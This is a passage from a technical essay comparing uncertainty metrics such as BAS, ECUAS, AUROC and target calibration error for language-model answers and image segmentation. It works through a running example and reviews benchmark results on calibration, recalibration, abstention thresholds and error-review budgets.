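The pattern holds for every n. Chow's cost of a decision equals the regret of the previous section (t for releasing a wrong answer, 1 − t for withholding a right one) plus γ whenever the answer is wrong. The weights make this extra part average out to 1 for each wrong answer. ECUAS_n is therefore the error rate plus a proper score for the confidences, and BAS is the accuracy minus a proper score for the confidences. When several methods score the same answers, the first part is the same for all of them, and ECUAS_1 ranks the methods exactly as the Brier score does.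 (With a short list of options, as in a four-way multiple-choice test, the range of γ is shorter and ECUAS_0 no longer equals 1 − BAS.)

In the running example, the results are:

| | A at face value | B | A recalibrated | 0.70 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAS | 0.133 | 0.412 | 0.484 | 0.339 |
| ECUAS_0 | 0.867 | 0.588 | 0.516 | 0.661 |
| ECUAS_1 | 0.559 | 0.470 | 0.430 | 0.510 |

Method A's BAS at face value is above zero, so averaged over all thresholds, a user does better with the model and A's confidences than without the model. But giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 yields a much higher BAS, 0.339. Zero is the BAS of always abstaining, which is a weak baseline for a model that is right 70% of the time. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy p has a BAS of p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and an evaluator can compare a confidence score with this baseline to see whether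 it adds anything. By this test, B adds 0.073 and recalibrated A adds 0.145. Perfect confidences would have a BAS of 0.70.

### Is BAS harder on overconfidence than log loss?

The *BAS* paper presents the score's asymmetry as its main difference from log loss. It describes log loss as penalizing overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically, and BAS as strongly penalizing overconfident errors while rewarding right answers only in proportion to their confidence.

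BAS and log loss weight regret almost equally for cautious users (high t), but BAS gives relaxed users (low t) much less weight. Multiplying points by 1 − t converts them to units of regret, so BAS, which averages points evenly over t, gives regret a weight of w(t) = 1/(1 − t). Log loss has w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is the same at t and 1 − t. Log loss gives every tenfold range of penalties a weight of 2.30. BAS gives the range from 100 to 1,000 a weight of 2.29, the range from 1 to 10 a weight of 1.70, and the range from 0.01 to 0.1 only 0.09.

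Log loss is therefore symmetric in the sense that a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 gets the same loss as a right answer with a confidence of 0.01. It does not penalize overstating and understating a given probability equally. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, reporting 0.99 raises the expected log loss by 0.144, and reporting 0.81 raises it by 0.031. Expected BAS falls by similar amounts, 0.140 and 0.026. The metrics differ more on answers that are probably wrong. If the chance is 0.1, reporting 0.01 raises the expected log loss by 0.144 and reporting 0.19 raises it by 0.031, so log loss now penalizes understatement more. Either mistake lowers expected BAS by less than 0.005, because few users would want such an answer at either confidence.

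The paper gives an extreme example of this contrast. Two models each give one right answer and one wrong answer, the first with confidence 0.999 in both and the second with 0.001 in both. They tie on log loss (3.45) and on the Brier score (0.50), but BAS is −2.45 for the first and 0.0005 for the second. Most people who rely on a model's answers would also favor the second model, which has the higher BAS, since its low confidence only leads it to withhold a right answer.

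The distinction has mattered little on real models so far. The paper finds that BAS and log loss are highly correlated across its models and datasets. It explains that current models are overconfident far more often than underconfident, so the term ln(1 − s) dominates both scores. Log loss and the Brier score average over the same decisions as BAS with different weightings, so the paper goes too far when its comparison table lists only BAS as having a decision-theoretic derivation.

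### Twelve models on three sets of questions

The *BAS* benchmark asked twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The questions came from SimpleQA, MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students).

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA accuracy | MedQA BAS | AIME accuracy | AIME BAS |
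|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | −0.63 | 91.8% | 0.76 | 65.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.70 | 11.7% | −5.06 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.74 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | −0.90 | 91.0% | 0.73 | 55.0% | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | −1.09 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 43.3% | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | 86.9% | 0.68 | 85.0% | 0.48 |
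| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 8.3% | −3.81 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 84.8% | 0.57 | 30.0% | −1.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 79.8% | 0.48 | 11.7% | −5.01 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | −1.63 | 80.0% | 0.47 | 5.0% | −1.68 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 15.0% | −6.52 |

On SimpleQA every model scores below zero, so averaged over the even spread of thresholds, users would have done better never consulting the model than trusting its stated confidence. On MedQA every model scores above zero, but much of that comes from accuracy. With a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, GPT-4o would score 0.70, the same as with its stated confidences, and Phi-4 would score 0.49, 0.10 more than with its stated confidences. Mistral Large's stated confidences raise its score the most, by 0.10 over the constant, although it has the lowest accuracy on MedQA.

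The paper also reports that more accurate models tend to have a higher BAS, and takes this as a sign that they give more reliable confidences. Some of this relationship follows from the definition of BAS, since accuracy is one of its two parts. The paper reports similar trends in ECE and AURC, but these don't settle whether the confidences are more reliable, because AURC also depends on accuracy and ECE is bound to be large for an overconfident model that gets nearly everything wrong.

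The comparison of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on SimpleQA best supports the new metric. Their accuracies are 19.4% and 20.2%, their ECEs 68.1% and 68.8%, and their AURCs 0.75 and 0.74, but their BAS values are −2.97 and −1.26. The paper attributes the gap to wrong answers with confidences very close to 1, of which Llama has more. The benchmark caps confidences at 0.9999, so a wrong answer stated with certainty scores −8.21, while the same answer at 0.95 scores −2.05. By a rough calculation, raising the confidence of wrong answers from 0.95 to the cap on 28 of every 100 questions would account for the whole gap while adding only 1.4 percentage points to the ECE.

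A user who has labelled answers can remove this difference. The researchers fitted an order-preserving recalibration to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Llama's BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02, and the other four models they recalibrated ended between 0.00 and 0.03. The paper calls this a substantial improvement, and it is one for anyone who had trusted the raw scores, but 0.02 is barely better than never answering. Llama would get the same BAS with a constant confidence of 0.194, its accuracy. From the recalibrated scores, a user can learn that the model is usually wrong on such questions, but very little about which answers are right.

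For the same reason, the paper's finding that 50 to 100 labelled answers are enough to recalibrate GPT-oss-120b is less impressive than it looks. BAS was −0.07 with 10 labelled answers and zero to three decimal places with 50, but a system that abstains on everything also scores zero, and it takes few labels to learn that a model is right only 12% of the time.

Changing the prompt raised BAS without requiring any labels. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, then taking the most likely, raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42. This method scored best of the four prompting methods for each of the five models tested, but all five scores remained below zero.

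### Applying BAS to agents

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, applied BAS to the decision of whether to accept an agent's finished work. An agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task over many steps with tools, and these agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. In the proposed method, a second model splits the claim "the task is done" into smaller claims, rates each one against the record of what the agent did, and multiplies the ratings.

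This method had the highest BAS on all three benchmarks, with 0.37 on software repairs, 0.08 on office workflows and 0.14 on tasks that need specialized skills. Asking the second model directly for a confidence gave 0.27, −0.57 and −0.33. However, using each agent's average success rate on a benchmark as the confidence for all its runs there would have scored about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15, slightly more than the method each time. The method therefore adds little beyond what the success rate would provide. It may still be worth having, because finding the success rate requires labelled runs, and King and colleagues designed their method for cases without any.

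One baseline had a BAS of 0.36 on software repairs, even though it ranked successes against failures slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.47). Its confidences clustered around 0.69, near the true success rate of 0.73. A score can thus get a respectable BAS without distinguishing successful repairs from failed ones.

King and colleagues also plot the average points at each threshold, and BAS is the area under that curve. At low thresholds all the methods score the same, because accepting everything is best. At high thresholds one of the overconfident baselines falls to −3.6 on the office workflows. A reader with a threshold of 0.6 can see from the plot, but not from BAS alone, that this loss doesn't affect them.

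### Hand-labelled trivia answers

Estienne and colleagues tested their metrics on 455 TriviaQA questions. For 256 of them the answers of every system matched a reference answer exactly, and the researchers judged the answers to the other 199 by hand. They took three confidences from each of seven models: the token probability of the answer, the model's stated number, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. These are the results for two of the models:

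| Model | Confidence | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS_0 | ECUAS_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | token probability | 0.119 | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | "True" | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | stated | 0.108 | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | token probability | 0.064 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
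| Gemini 2.5 Flash | "True" | 0.064 | 0.813 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | stated | 0.059 | 0.743 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

For Flash Lite, token probabilities and stated confidences have almost the same AURC (0.025 and 0.024), but token probabilities have a much lower, and so better, ECUAS_0 (0.272 against 0.462). A constant confidence would score about 0.37 on the answers paired with token probabilities and 0.35 on those paired with stated confidences. So on this measure, token probabilities help users, while stated confidences harm users who take them literally.

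At n = 1, all three of Flash Lite's scores beat a constant, and the gap between token probabilities and stated confidences shrinks to 0.006. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, token probabilities are best at n = 0 and stated confidences are best at n = 1, so an evaluator who publishes results for only one n partly determines which score appears best.

The same effect appeared with image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the large network VGG19 made fewer errors than the much smaller ResNet20 but was more overconfident. VGG19 scored better than ResNet20 at n = 1 and worse at n = 0. After recalibration it scored better at both settings, so the disagreement came from miscalibration, which a developer could correct.

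### Comparing systems that gave different answers

Estienne and colleagues warn against the common practice of comparing systems by the AUROC, ECE, Brier score or log loss of their confidences when the systems have given different answers. These metrics measure how well a confidence predicts whether an answer is right. If the answers differ, the outcomes to be predicted also differ, and comparing two systems' AUROCs is like comparing results from two different datasets. One system may have a higher AUROC because its mistakes were easier to spot.

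The running example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a better model corrects the 15 wrong answers in method A's weakest group while everything else stays the same, including the recalibrated confidences of 0.96, 0.57 and 0.25. Accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. No user is worse off, and users with low penalties get 15 more right answers. But the right answers in the weakest group now have lower confidence than the remaining wrong ones, so the AUROC falls from 0.855 to 0.614. The Brier score worsens from 0.130 to 0.205. BAS and ECUAS_1 both improve, with BAS rising from 0.484 to 0.527 and ECUAS_1 falling from 0.430 to 0.355.

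The practice is hard to avoid. A model may answer differently when it also states its confidence, which is why the error rates in the table above vary between methods for the same model. The AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.853 for Flash Lite are therefore not strictly comparable. The same caution applies to the ECEs in the *BAS* benchmark, although Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have nearly equal accuracy, so comparing them is probably still valid.

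Because BAS depends on the quality of both the answers and the confidences, a system can reach a given score by answering well with poor confidences or by answering less well with good ones. A developer can tell these cases apart by reporting the accuracy, the BAS with a constant confidence and the BAS after recalibration alongside the raw BAS. Method A has an accuracy of 0.70 and a raw BAS of 0.133. Its BAS rises to 0.339 with a constant confidence and to 0.484 after recalibration, so its confidences need recalibrating.

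### When a few answers decide the result

Because ln(1 − s) has no lower limit, a few confident errors can outweigh everything else in BAS and ECUAS_0. In one baseline, King and colleagues asked a model ten times whether the agent had succeeded and used the share of "yes" replies as the confidence. On the office workflows, this method was slightly better than asking the same model once for a confidence, as measured by ECE (0.45 against 0.49), Brier score (0.45 against 0.47) and AUROC (0.62 against 0.60), but its BAS was much worse (−13.72 against −0.57).

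The likely cause is that ten replies out of ten give a confidence of exactly 1, for which the penalty is infinite unless the evaluator caps the confidence. The original benchmark caps it at 0.9999, which makes the worst possible score −8.21, so King and colleagues must have set their cap closer to 1 to get a BAS of −13.72. The size of the score therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of cap as much as on the method. Adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the ten replies would turn 10/10 into 11/12, or 0.92, and a wrong answer would then score −1.57.

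Capping confidences at 0.9999 also leaves out every user with a threshold above that, which means a penalty of more than 9,999. If the most cautious user an evaluator has in mind has a penalty of 99, the matching cap is 0.99, and no error can score below −3.62. The capped score is still proper, so capping is a better way to limit the influence of extreme errors than deleting them as outliers. The *BAS* paper also offers weights of 2t or 3t², which instead put more emphasis on cautious users. In its test of three models, these weights lowered the scores but did not change the ranking on any dataset.

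A confident correct answer that the grader marks wrong hurts the score as much as a confident error. With hand labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidences had the best ECUAS_0 of its three methods (0.185, against 0.278 for token probabilities). Estienne and colleagues also graded the same answers automatically, using another language model wherever there was no exact match. The figures became 0.465 and 0.329, which reversed the order. The automatic grader counted about 33 errors among the 455 answers with stated confidences, and the human graders counted about 17. The net difference of about 16 labels added 0.28 to the metric, or nearly 8 units of cost per label, which is the cost of an error at a confidence above 0.999.

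GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA part of the BAS benchmark and agreed with human labels on all 200 answers the researchers checked, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. If 1.5% of a model's answers were right, stated with certainty and wrongly marked as errors, its BAS would fall by 0.14. A drop of that size wouldn't matter for Llama's score of −2.97. It could have reordered half the table on MedQA, but answers there are graded by comparing letters, which doesn't require a judge.

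### Users who tune the cut-off themselves

BAS and ECUAS assume that the user reads the confidence as a probability and compares it with a threshold derived from the costs. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may be unsuitable for a user who doesn't need probabilities and instead finds the best cut-off by trial on labelled data. Method A has the lowest BAS in the table when its confidences are taken at face value, yet it beats B at λ = 3 once the user moves the cut-off to 0.99. The relevant figure for this user is the BAS after recalibration, or the points earned at the tuned cut-off on fresh questions.

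A tuned cut-off may not carry over to other questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on small open models, using the probability each model gave that its own answer was true. Moon recalibrated these probabilities on labelled answers and applied a threshold outside the model. Moon compared this with a prompt that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain", which led them to abstain on about nine questions in ten. When the labels came from the same questions as the test, the external threshold clearly did better at t = 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, the external threshold did worse than the prompt at 0.75. Tuning a cut-off amounts to recalibrating, so a user who had tuned one on trivia would have had the same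 problem.

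## Why the best-ranked method may not improve decisions

AUROC does not mention costs, but choosing a method by its AUROC still amounts to assuming some. In 2009 the statistician David Hand worked out which ones, and Flores and colleagues restate his result in terms of regret (a cost of t for releasing a wrong answer and 1 − t for withholding a right one). If the scores are calibrated and a share π of the answers is right, then

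AUROC = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π))

The average uses the model's own scores as thresholds, so each answer with a confidence of 0.96 adds one hypothetical user with a threshold of 0.96.

Recalibrated A gives 0.96 to 50 answers, 0.57 to 30 and 0.25 to 20. With these values as thresholds, the regret per question is 0.028, 0.107 and 0.075, and the average weighted by the number of answers is 0.061. With π = 0.7 the divisor is 0.42, so the score is 1 − 0.061/0.42 = 0.855, as before. For method B, half the imaginary users have a threshold of 0.9 and half 0.5. Their average regret is 0.11, which gives a score of 0.738.

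AUROC therefore tests the two methods on different users. Half of A's have a penalty λ of 24, while B's have penalties of 9 and 1, and nobody chose these penalties. Hand objected, as Flores and colleagues report, that the model itself ends up determining how bad it is to miss a cancer diagnosis. Computing AUROC over only part of its curve doesn't remove the problem, because the model's scores still set the weights within that part. Hand proposed choosing a distribution of costs beforehand, as Schneider and colleagues do with their prior-weighted metrics.

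The formula also assumes calibrated scores. Method A has the same AUROC before and after recalibration, so its AUROC reflects decisions that the method supports only after recalibration.

### Fixed quotas

These objections matter less when a service has to answer a set number of questions, because then only the order of the scores counts. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking metrics for this case. If the quota is known, the natural measure is the share of answers within it that are right. If the quota will vary, they recommend AUROC.

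The second recommendation is exactly justified when every quota from 1 to 100 is equally likely. A right answer in position 10 counts toward every quota of 10 or more, so the average number of right answers depends only on their positions, as does AUROC. The average is 42.8 under method A and 40.4 under B, compared with 35.4 for a random order and 45.9 for a perfect one. Each 0.01 increase in AUROC adds 0.21 right answers to the average.

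A quota can also limit checking, as when a reviewer has time for only the 20 answers with the lowest confidence. Those 20 contain 15 of the 30 errors under A and 10 on average under B, so A, which has the higher AUROC, is better here. This advantage holds only if the quota is sensible. At λ = 3, a service using A scores 20 points if it must answer 80 questions and 42 if it can stop after 50.

The method with the higher AUROC may not catch the most errors when reviewers can check only a fixed share of cases. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared two scores for finding wrong pixels when a program marks every pixel of a medical image as, for instance, blood vessel or background. One score measures how close the pixel's probability is to one half, which requires no extra runs of the program. The other, test-time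 augmentation, runs the program on flipped and rotated copies of the image and measures how much the results differ. Augmentation had the higher AUROC in seven of nine combinations of dataset and program, by a small margin on average. But in four of the nine, the score with the higher AUROC did not catch more errors than the other when reviewers could check 20% of the pixels.

AUROC was a better guide when the methods were further apart. Maganti and Gowda also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off. With equal numbers of runs, augmentation had the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons. At the 20% budget, it also caught more errors than dropout in all nine combinations, by 9 to 35 percentage points. An earlier study of retinal images, Maganti's *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), also found that augmentation had the better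 AUROC (0.881 against 0.722), supported better deferral and ran 3.1 times faster. That AUROC gap is probably too large, because dropout was active only near the network's output, which the later study found understates how well dropout works.

The best method can depend on what the reviewer checks as well as how much they check. On one set of retinal images, Maganti and Gowda kept the predictions fixed and changed only the unit of review, for example from single pixels to blocks or connected regions. The preferred method changed in 62.9% of the settings they tried. On polyp images, dropout caught 46% of errors when the units were fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 80% when they were the most uncertain patches. Similarly, a team reviewing long answers from a language model can check sentences or whole answers, and an AUROC computed on one unit may not carry over to the other.

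Maganti and Gowda assume that reviewers correct everything they look at, and they ran no study with human readers. On the retinal images, two human annotators disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, so some of what the protocol counts as an error is a disagreement between people. Every score was close to chance at detecting errors on these images.

### Improvements that change no decision

Most users have no quota, so a better ranking helps them only if it moves answers across their threshold. At λ = 1/4, where every group in the example is worth showing, even perfect scores would add only 7.5 points, the total penalty for the 30 errors.

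An uncertainty score can also improve decisions less when the model is rarely wrong. If 97 of 100 answers are right and λ = 3, always answering earns 88 points, while using a perfect uncertainty score would earn 97. The perfect score adds 9 points, compared with 70 in the running example, although its AUROC would be 1 in both cases.

Even when a score can help, a better ranking may not change which answers a user releases. Suppose a researcher refines method A by splitting its middle group of 30 answers into two groups of 15, one with 14 right answers and the other with 3. The AUROC rises from 0.855 to 0.894. A user with λ = 3 gains 11 points, since the first new group is now worth releasing. A user with λ = 20 stays at 8 points, because their threshold for releasing an answer is just above 0.95 and that group is right only 93% of the time.

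In the tamoxifen comparison by Flores and colleagues, logistic regression with breast density as an input had the highest AUROC, 0.606, but the adjusted XGBoost model, with an AUROC of 0.591, was best at the thresholds used for prescribing the drug. Both AUROCs are low and close together, so AUROC was only a weak reason to prefer either model.

### Method C

A score can also be the best at the threshold in use despite a poor overall ranking. Method C gives 30 of the 100 answers a confidence of 1.00, and all 30 are right. It gives the other 70 a confidence of 0.571, and 40 of them are right. Like B, it is perfectly calibrated on these answers.

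| | A recalibrated | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.108 | 0.162 | 0.147 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
| BAS | 0.484 | 0.412 | 0.446 |
| Points at λ = 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Points at λ = 3 | 42 | 30 | 30 |
| Points at λ = 9 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Points at λ = 20 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Points at λ = 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

C has the lowest AUROC of the three and doesn't rank first on any metric in the table. Yet it earns the most for any user with a penalty above 9, and above 24 it is the only one that earns anything. Its AUROC is low because it can't rank the 70 answers in its large group against each other, but a user with λ = 20 would withhold all 70 anyway.

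AUROC can't show whether one method is better for every user or only on average. Recalibrated A is at least as good as B at every penalty, so ranking A above B is safe for all of them. Whether A is better than C depends on the penalty. Their lines cross at λ = 9 on a plot of points against λ, and any average hides the crossing.

### How many answers a strict threshold needs

C's lead at λ = 20 may be luck, because it rests on 30 answers, all of them right. If C's true error rate in that group were 9.5%, it would still get all 30 right in one sample in twenty, so an error rate of up to about 10% is consistent with the data at the usual 95% level. At an error rate of 9.5%, releasing the group would lose about 30 points instead of earning 30. A group with a true accuracy of 96%, the figure observed for A's best group, would get all 30 right about 29% of the time.

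If n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The next table gives the number of labelled answers an evaluator needs in order to show, at the 95% level, that a group meets a threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty λ | Answers needed, no errors | Answers needed, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 149 | 236 |
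| 0.99 | 99 | 299 | 473 |

These must all be answers from the most confident group. If that group contains 30% of the answers, as in method C, supporting a threshold of 0.98 takes about 500 labelled answers in total. An evaluator who compares many scores and picks the one with the lowest error rate in its most confident group needs even more, because some score is likely to have done well by chance.

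### Entropy scores under strict error limits

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues examined how uncertainty scores behave when a system has to keep its error rate low. They ran four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the options removed). For each question they took one answer and ten extra samples, from which they computed semantic entropy. They also trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be right, and combined the two scores.

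They measured AUROC and two quantities closer to how the scores are used. Excess AURC is the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the model's accuracy. For target calibration error (TCE), they set target error rates from 5% to 30% and used 150 labelled questions to choose a cut-off for each, releasing as many answers as the target allowed. They then applied each cut-off to 150 other questions and averaged the distance between the target and the resulting error rate.

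| Model and questions | Score | AUROC | Excess AURC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| | combined | 0.863 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| | combined | 0.910 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.170 | 0.215 |
| | combined | 0.785 | 0.138 | 0.057 |
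| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| | combined | 0.791 | 0.114 | 0.061 |

For Llama, semantic entropy leads on AUROC and on both other measures. For Ministral, it leads on AUROC but not on the others. For Qwen, the combined score has the better AUROC, but semantic entropy stays closer to the targets. Across all twelve pairs of model and question set, whichever of the seven methods had the best AUROC also had the best excess AURC in seven pairs and the best TCE in four. A method picked at random would be best in fewer than two pairs on average, so AUROC is informative, but it is a poor guide to which cut-offs will meet their targets.

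Phillips and colleagues trace the failures to answers that are "confidently wrong". If all ten samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and on TriviaQA many of Qwen's wrong answers had an entropy of zero or close to it. No cut-off can separate these from right answers with the same score. This creates what the paper calls a risk floor, an error rate that the system can't get below without refusing nearly everything. Method B's floor is 10%, the error rate of its best group, so it can't help anyone with a penalty above 9. Ten samples are also too few for fine distinctions, since a model that gives the same reply 90% of the time will produce ten identical replies in 35% of cases.

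The evidence that adding the probe helps is weaker than the evidence for the problem it is meant to fix. On BioASQ, entropy-based scores for Ministral couldn't get the error rate below 15% without answering very few questions, and adding the probe lowered this limit. But semantic entropy's TCE there was 0.071, with a standard deviation of about 0.034 over resampled data, against 0.061 for the combination. The Gemma figure of 0.215 has a standard deviation of about 0.15. To meet a 5% target, a score that releases answers to 45 of the 150 labelled questions can include at most two errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13%. Choosing the cut-off that releases the most answers increases the risk of missing the target, because it favours cut-offs at which few errors happened to occur.

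TCE is also a questionable measure of decision quality. It penalizes an error rate 3 percentage points below the target as much as one 3 percentage points above. If no cut-off meets any of the targets and the system never answers, Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate. This almost certainly explains why six of the seven methods have the same TCE of 0.657 for Gemma on MedicalQA, where it got 17% of the questions right. A system that never answers earns zero points, while one that answers and overshoots its target by 20 percentage points loses points if the target reflects the user's penalty, yet gets a far better TCE.

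A limit on the error rate differs from a penalty, even when the numbers seem to match. Suppose a manager allows an error rate of 20%, thinking of a threshold of 0.8 and hence λ = 4. Method A can answer its top 80 questions within this limit, since 15 errors in 80 is 18.75%. That earns 65 − 60 = 5 points, while answering only the top 50 earns 40. The next 30 answers are right only 57% of the time and lose 35 points, but the first 50 have few enough errors to keep the average under the limit. The threshold rule judges each group separately, so a system tuned to an average error rate will release answers that the rule would withhold.

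### Reordering and recalibrating

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, asked why real systems fall short of the ideal order, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. With an ideal score, the system in the example would be 100% accurate until it had answered 70 questions. When it answers 50 questions, its accuracy falls short of the ideal by 4 percentage points with A, 10 with B and 17 with C. At 30 questions, the shortfalls are 4, 10 and 0. The excess AURC is the area under this gap across all shares of questions answered.

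They bound the gap by the sum of five sources:

- questions whose answers are unpredictable even for the best possible model
- the limits of the model being used
- ranking error, when confidence doesn't follow the true chance of being right
- sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases
- practical faults, such as imperfect training or a change in the data

A user can't remove the first of these, and a better uncertainty score mainly reduces the third. Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images support this breakdown. Noisier labels and weaker models widened the gap, while combining five separately trained networks narrowed it by changing how the predictions were ranked.

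Rabanser and Papernot ran a small test on Google's Gemma 3 language models, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 56.2% to 68.9%, and lowered the excess AURC from 0.114 to 0.091. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5% and the excess AURC fell from 0.107 to 0.082. They take this as a sign that a more capable model reduces the gap.

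The larger model has a lower excess AURC, but apparently only because it makes fewer mistakes. For a model with accuracy a, a random order has an excess AURC of −a ln a, which is 0.324 for the small model on ARC-Challenge and 0.257 for the large one. Both models' actual values are about 35% of the random one. On MMLU the shares are 35% for the small model and 37% for the large. The larger model is more useful because it is right more often, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the small model's. The difference in excess AURC between the easiest quarter of MMLU (0.018) and the noisiest (0.316) needs the same caution. The quarters were chosen partly by whether language models agreed with people, so the easiest quarter probably contains few errors to misrank.

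Recalibration that keeps the questions in the same order doesn't change the gap, because a system that answers the top 50 questions still answers the same 50. Temperature scaling can reorder answers slightly when there are more than two options, but in these tests it lowered ECE and left the gap largely unchanged. Maganti and Gowda make the same point about review budgets, and Maganti also calls calibration the wrong target for deferral.

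That conclusion holds for a user with a quota but not for one with a penalty. Recalibrating method A left the order of its answers unchanged but gained 62 points at λ = 3, because the system then answered 50 questions instead of 100. The order determines which answers a system should release first, and a user with a known penalty relies on calibration to decide how far down the list to go.

### Cut-offs on new data

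Developers often have to set a cut-off using labelled answers from a different subject than the one users ask about. Suppose a developer sets method A's cut-off at 0.99 on the original questions and then moves the system to a harder subject. The system now gets 40 of the 50 answers scored 0.99 right, 8 of the 30 scored 0.95, and none of the 20 scored 0.90. The AUROC barely changes, from 0.855 to 0.853. But at λ = 3 the system earns 10 points instead of 42, and at λ = 9 it loses 50 points instead of earning 30.

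A stable AUROC on new data is therefore weak evidence that decisions will remain as good. Maganti trained a program on one set of retinal images and applied it to two others. AUROC stayed above 0.83 although segmentation quality fell by 6.5 points. Maganti considers this encouraging for use at other sites, which is fair when reviewers have a fixed budget, but the result does not show whether a cut-off chosen on the original images would still release an acceptable share of errors.

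The order in which a score ranks cases can also get worse. Maganti and Gowda trained small models to estimate the chance of error from the uncertainty and other features. On their own data, these models caught more errors at the 20% budget in 16 of 18 settings. Maganti and Gowda then applied such models to other datasets or other segmentation programs, in 18 pairs, and compared the AURCs. The transferred model was significantly worse than one trained on the new data in nine pairs and better in four. Compared with the raw uncertainty, it was better in eight and worse in seven. In the worst case the AURC nearly tripled, from 0.0082 to 0.0236. Similarly, when Moon tested language models on questions about obscure people, a cut-off tuned on trivia did worse than a plain instruction.

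### The cost of the score itself

Benchmarks usually treat uncertainty scores as free. Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers per question, and a second program must then compare their meanings, in up to 45 pairs. Suppose method A works this way and method B uses token probabilities, which cost nothing. At λ = 3, recalibrated A earns 12 points more than B per 100 questions. If a right answer is worth $1, that $12 must cover 1,000 extra answers, so sampling is worthwhile only if each extra answer costs less than 1.2 cents.

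At a price of $10 per million tokens, a 100-token reply costs a tenth of a cent, so the samples cost $1 and A is the better choice. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before replying, the samples cost $100 and B is much better, even though the AUROCs are the same. An operator could also spend the money on a stronger model, which might correct some of the errors that a score can only flag.

A trained probe avoids most of this computation. Phillips and colleagues say that their gains require only one run of the language model, but this is true only of the versions that combine the probe with token probabilities or with a second probe that predicts the entropy. The version that combines the probe with semantic entropy itself, which was often the best, still needs the ten samples. On TriviaQA with Qwen, replacing the samples with the second probe raised the excess AURC from 0.046 to 0.057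 and lowered the TCE from 0.077 to 0.064, which looks like a good trade for avoiding ten extra answers per question.

The ranking can also depend on how much computing each method gets. With six runs each, augmentation had a higher AUROC than dropout on all four of Maganti and Gowda's datasets. When they increased dropout to 50 runs and kept augmentation at six, dropout matched augmentation on one dataset and beat it on retinal images, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.858. Whether that 0.02 gain justifies about eight times the computing depends on how many more errors the reviewers would catch and how much harm those errors would have done.

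## Passing hard questions to a larger model or a search tool

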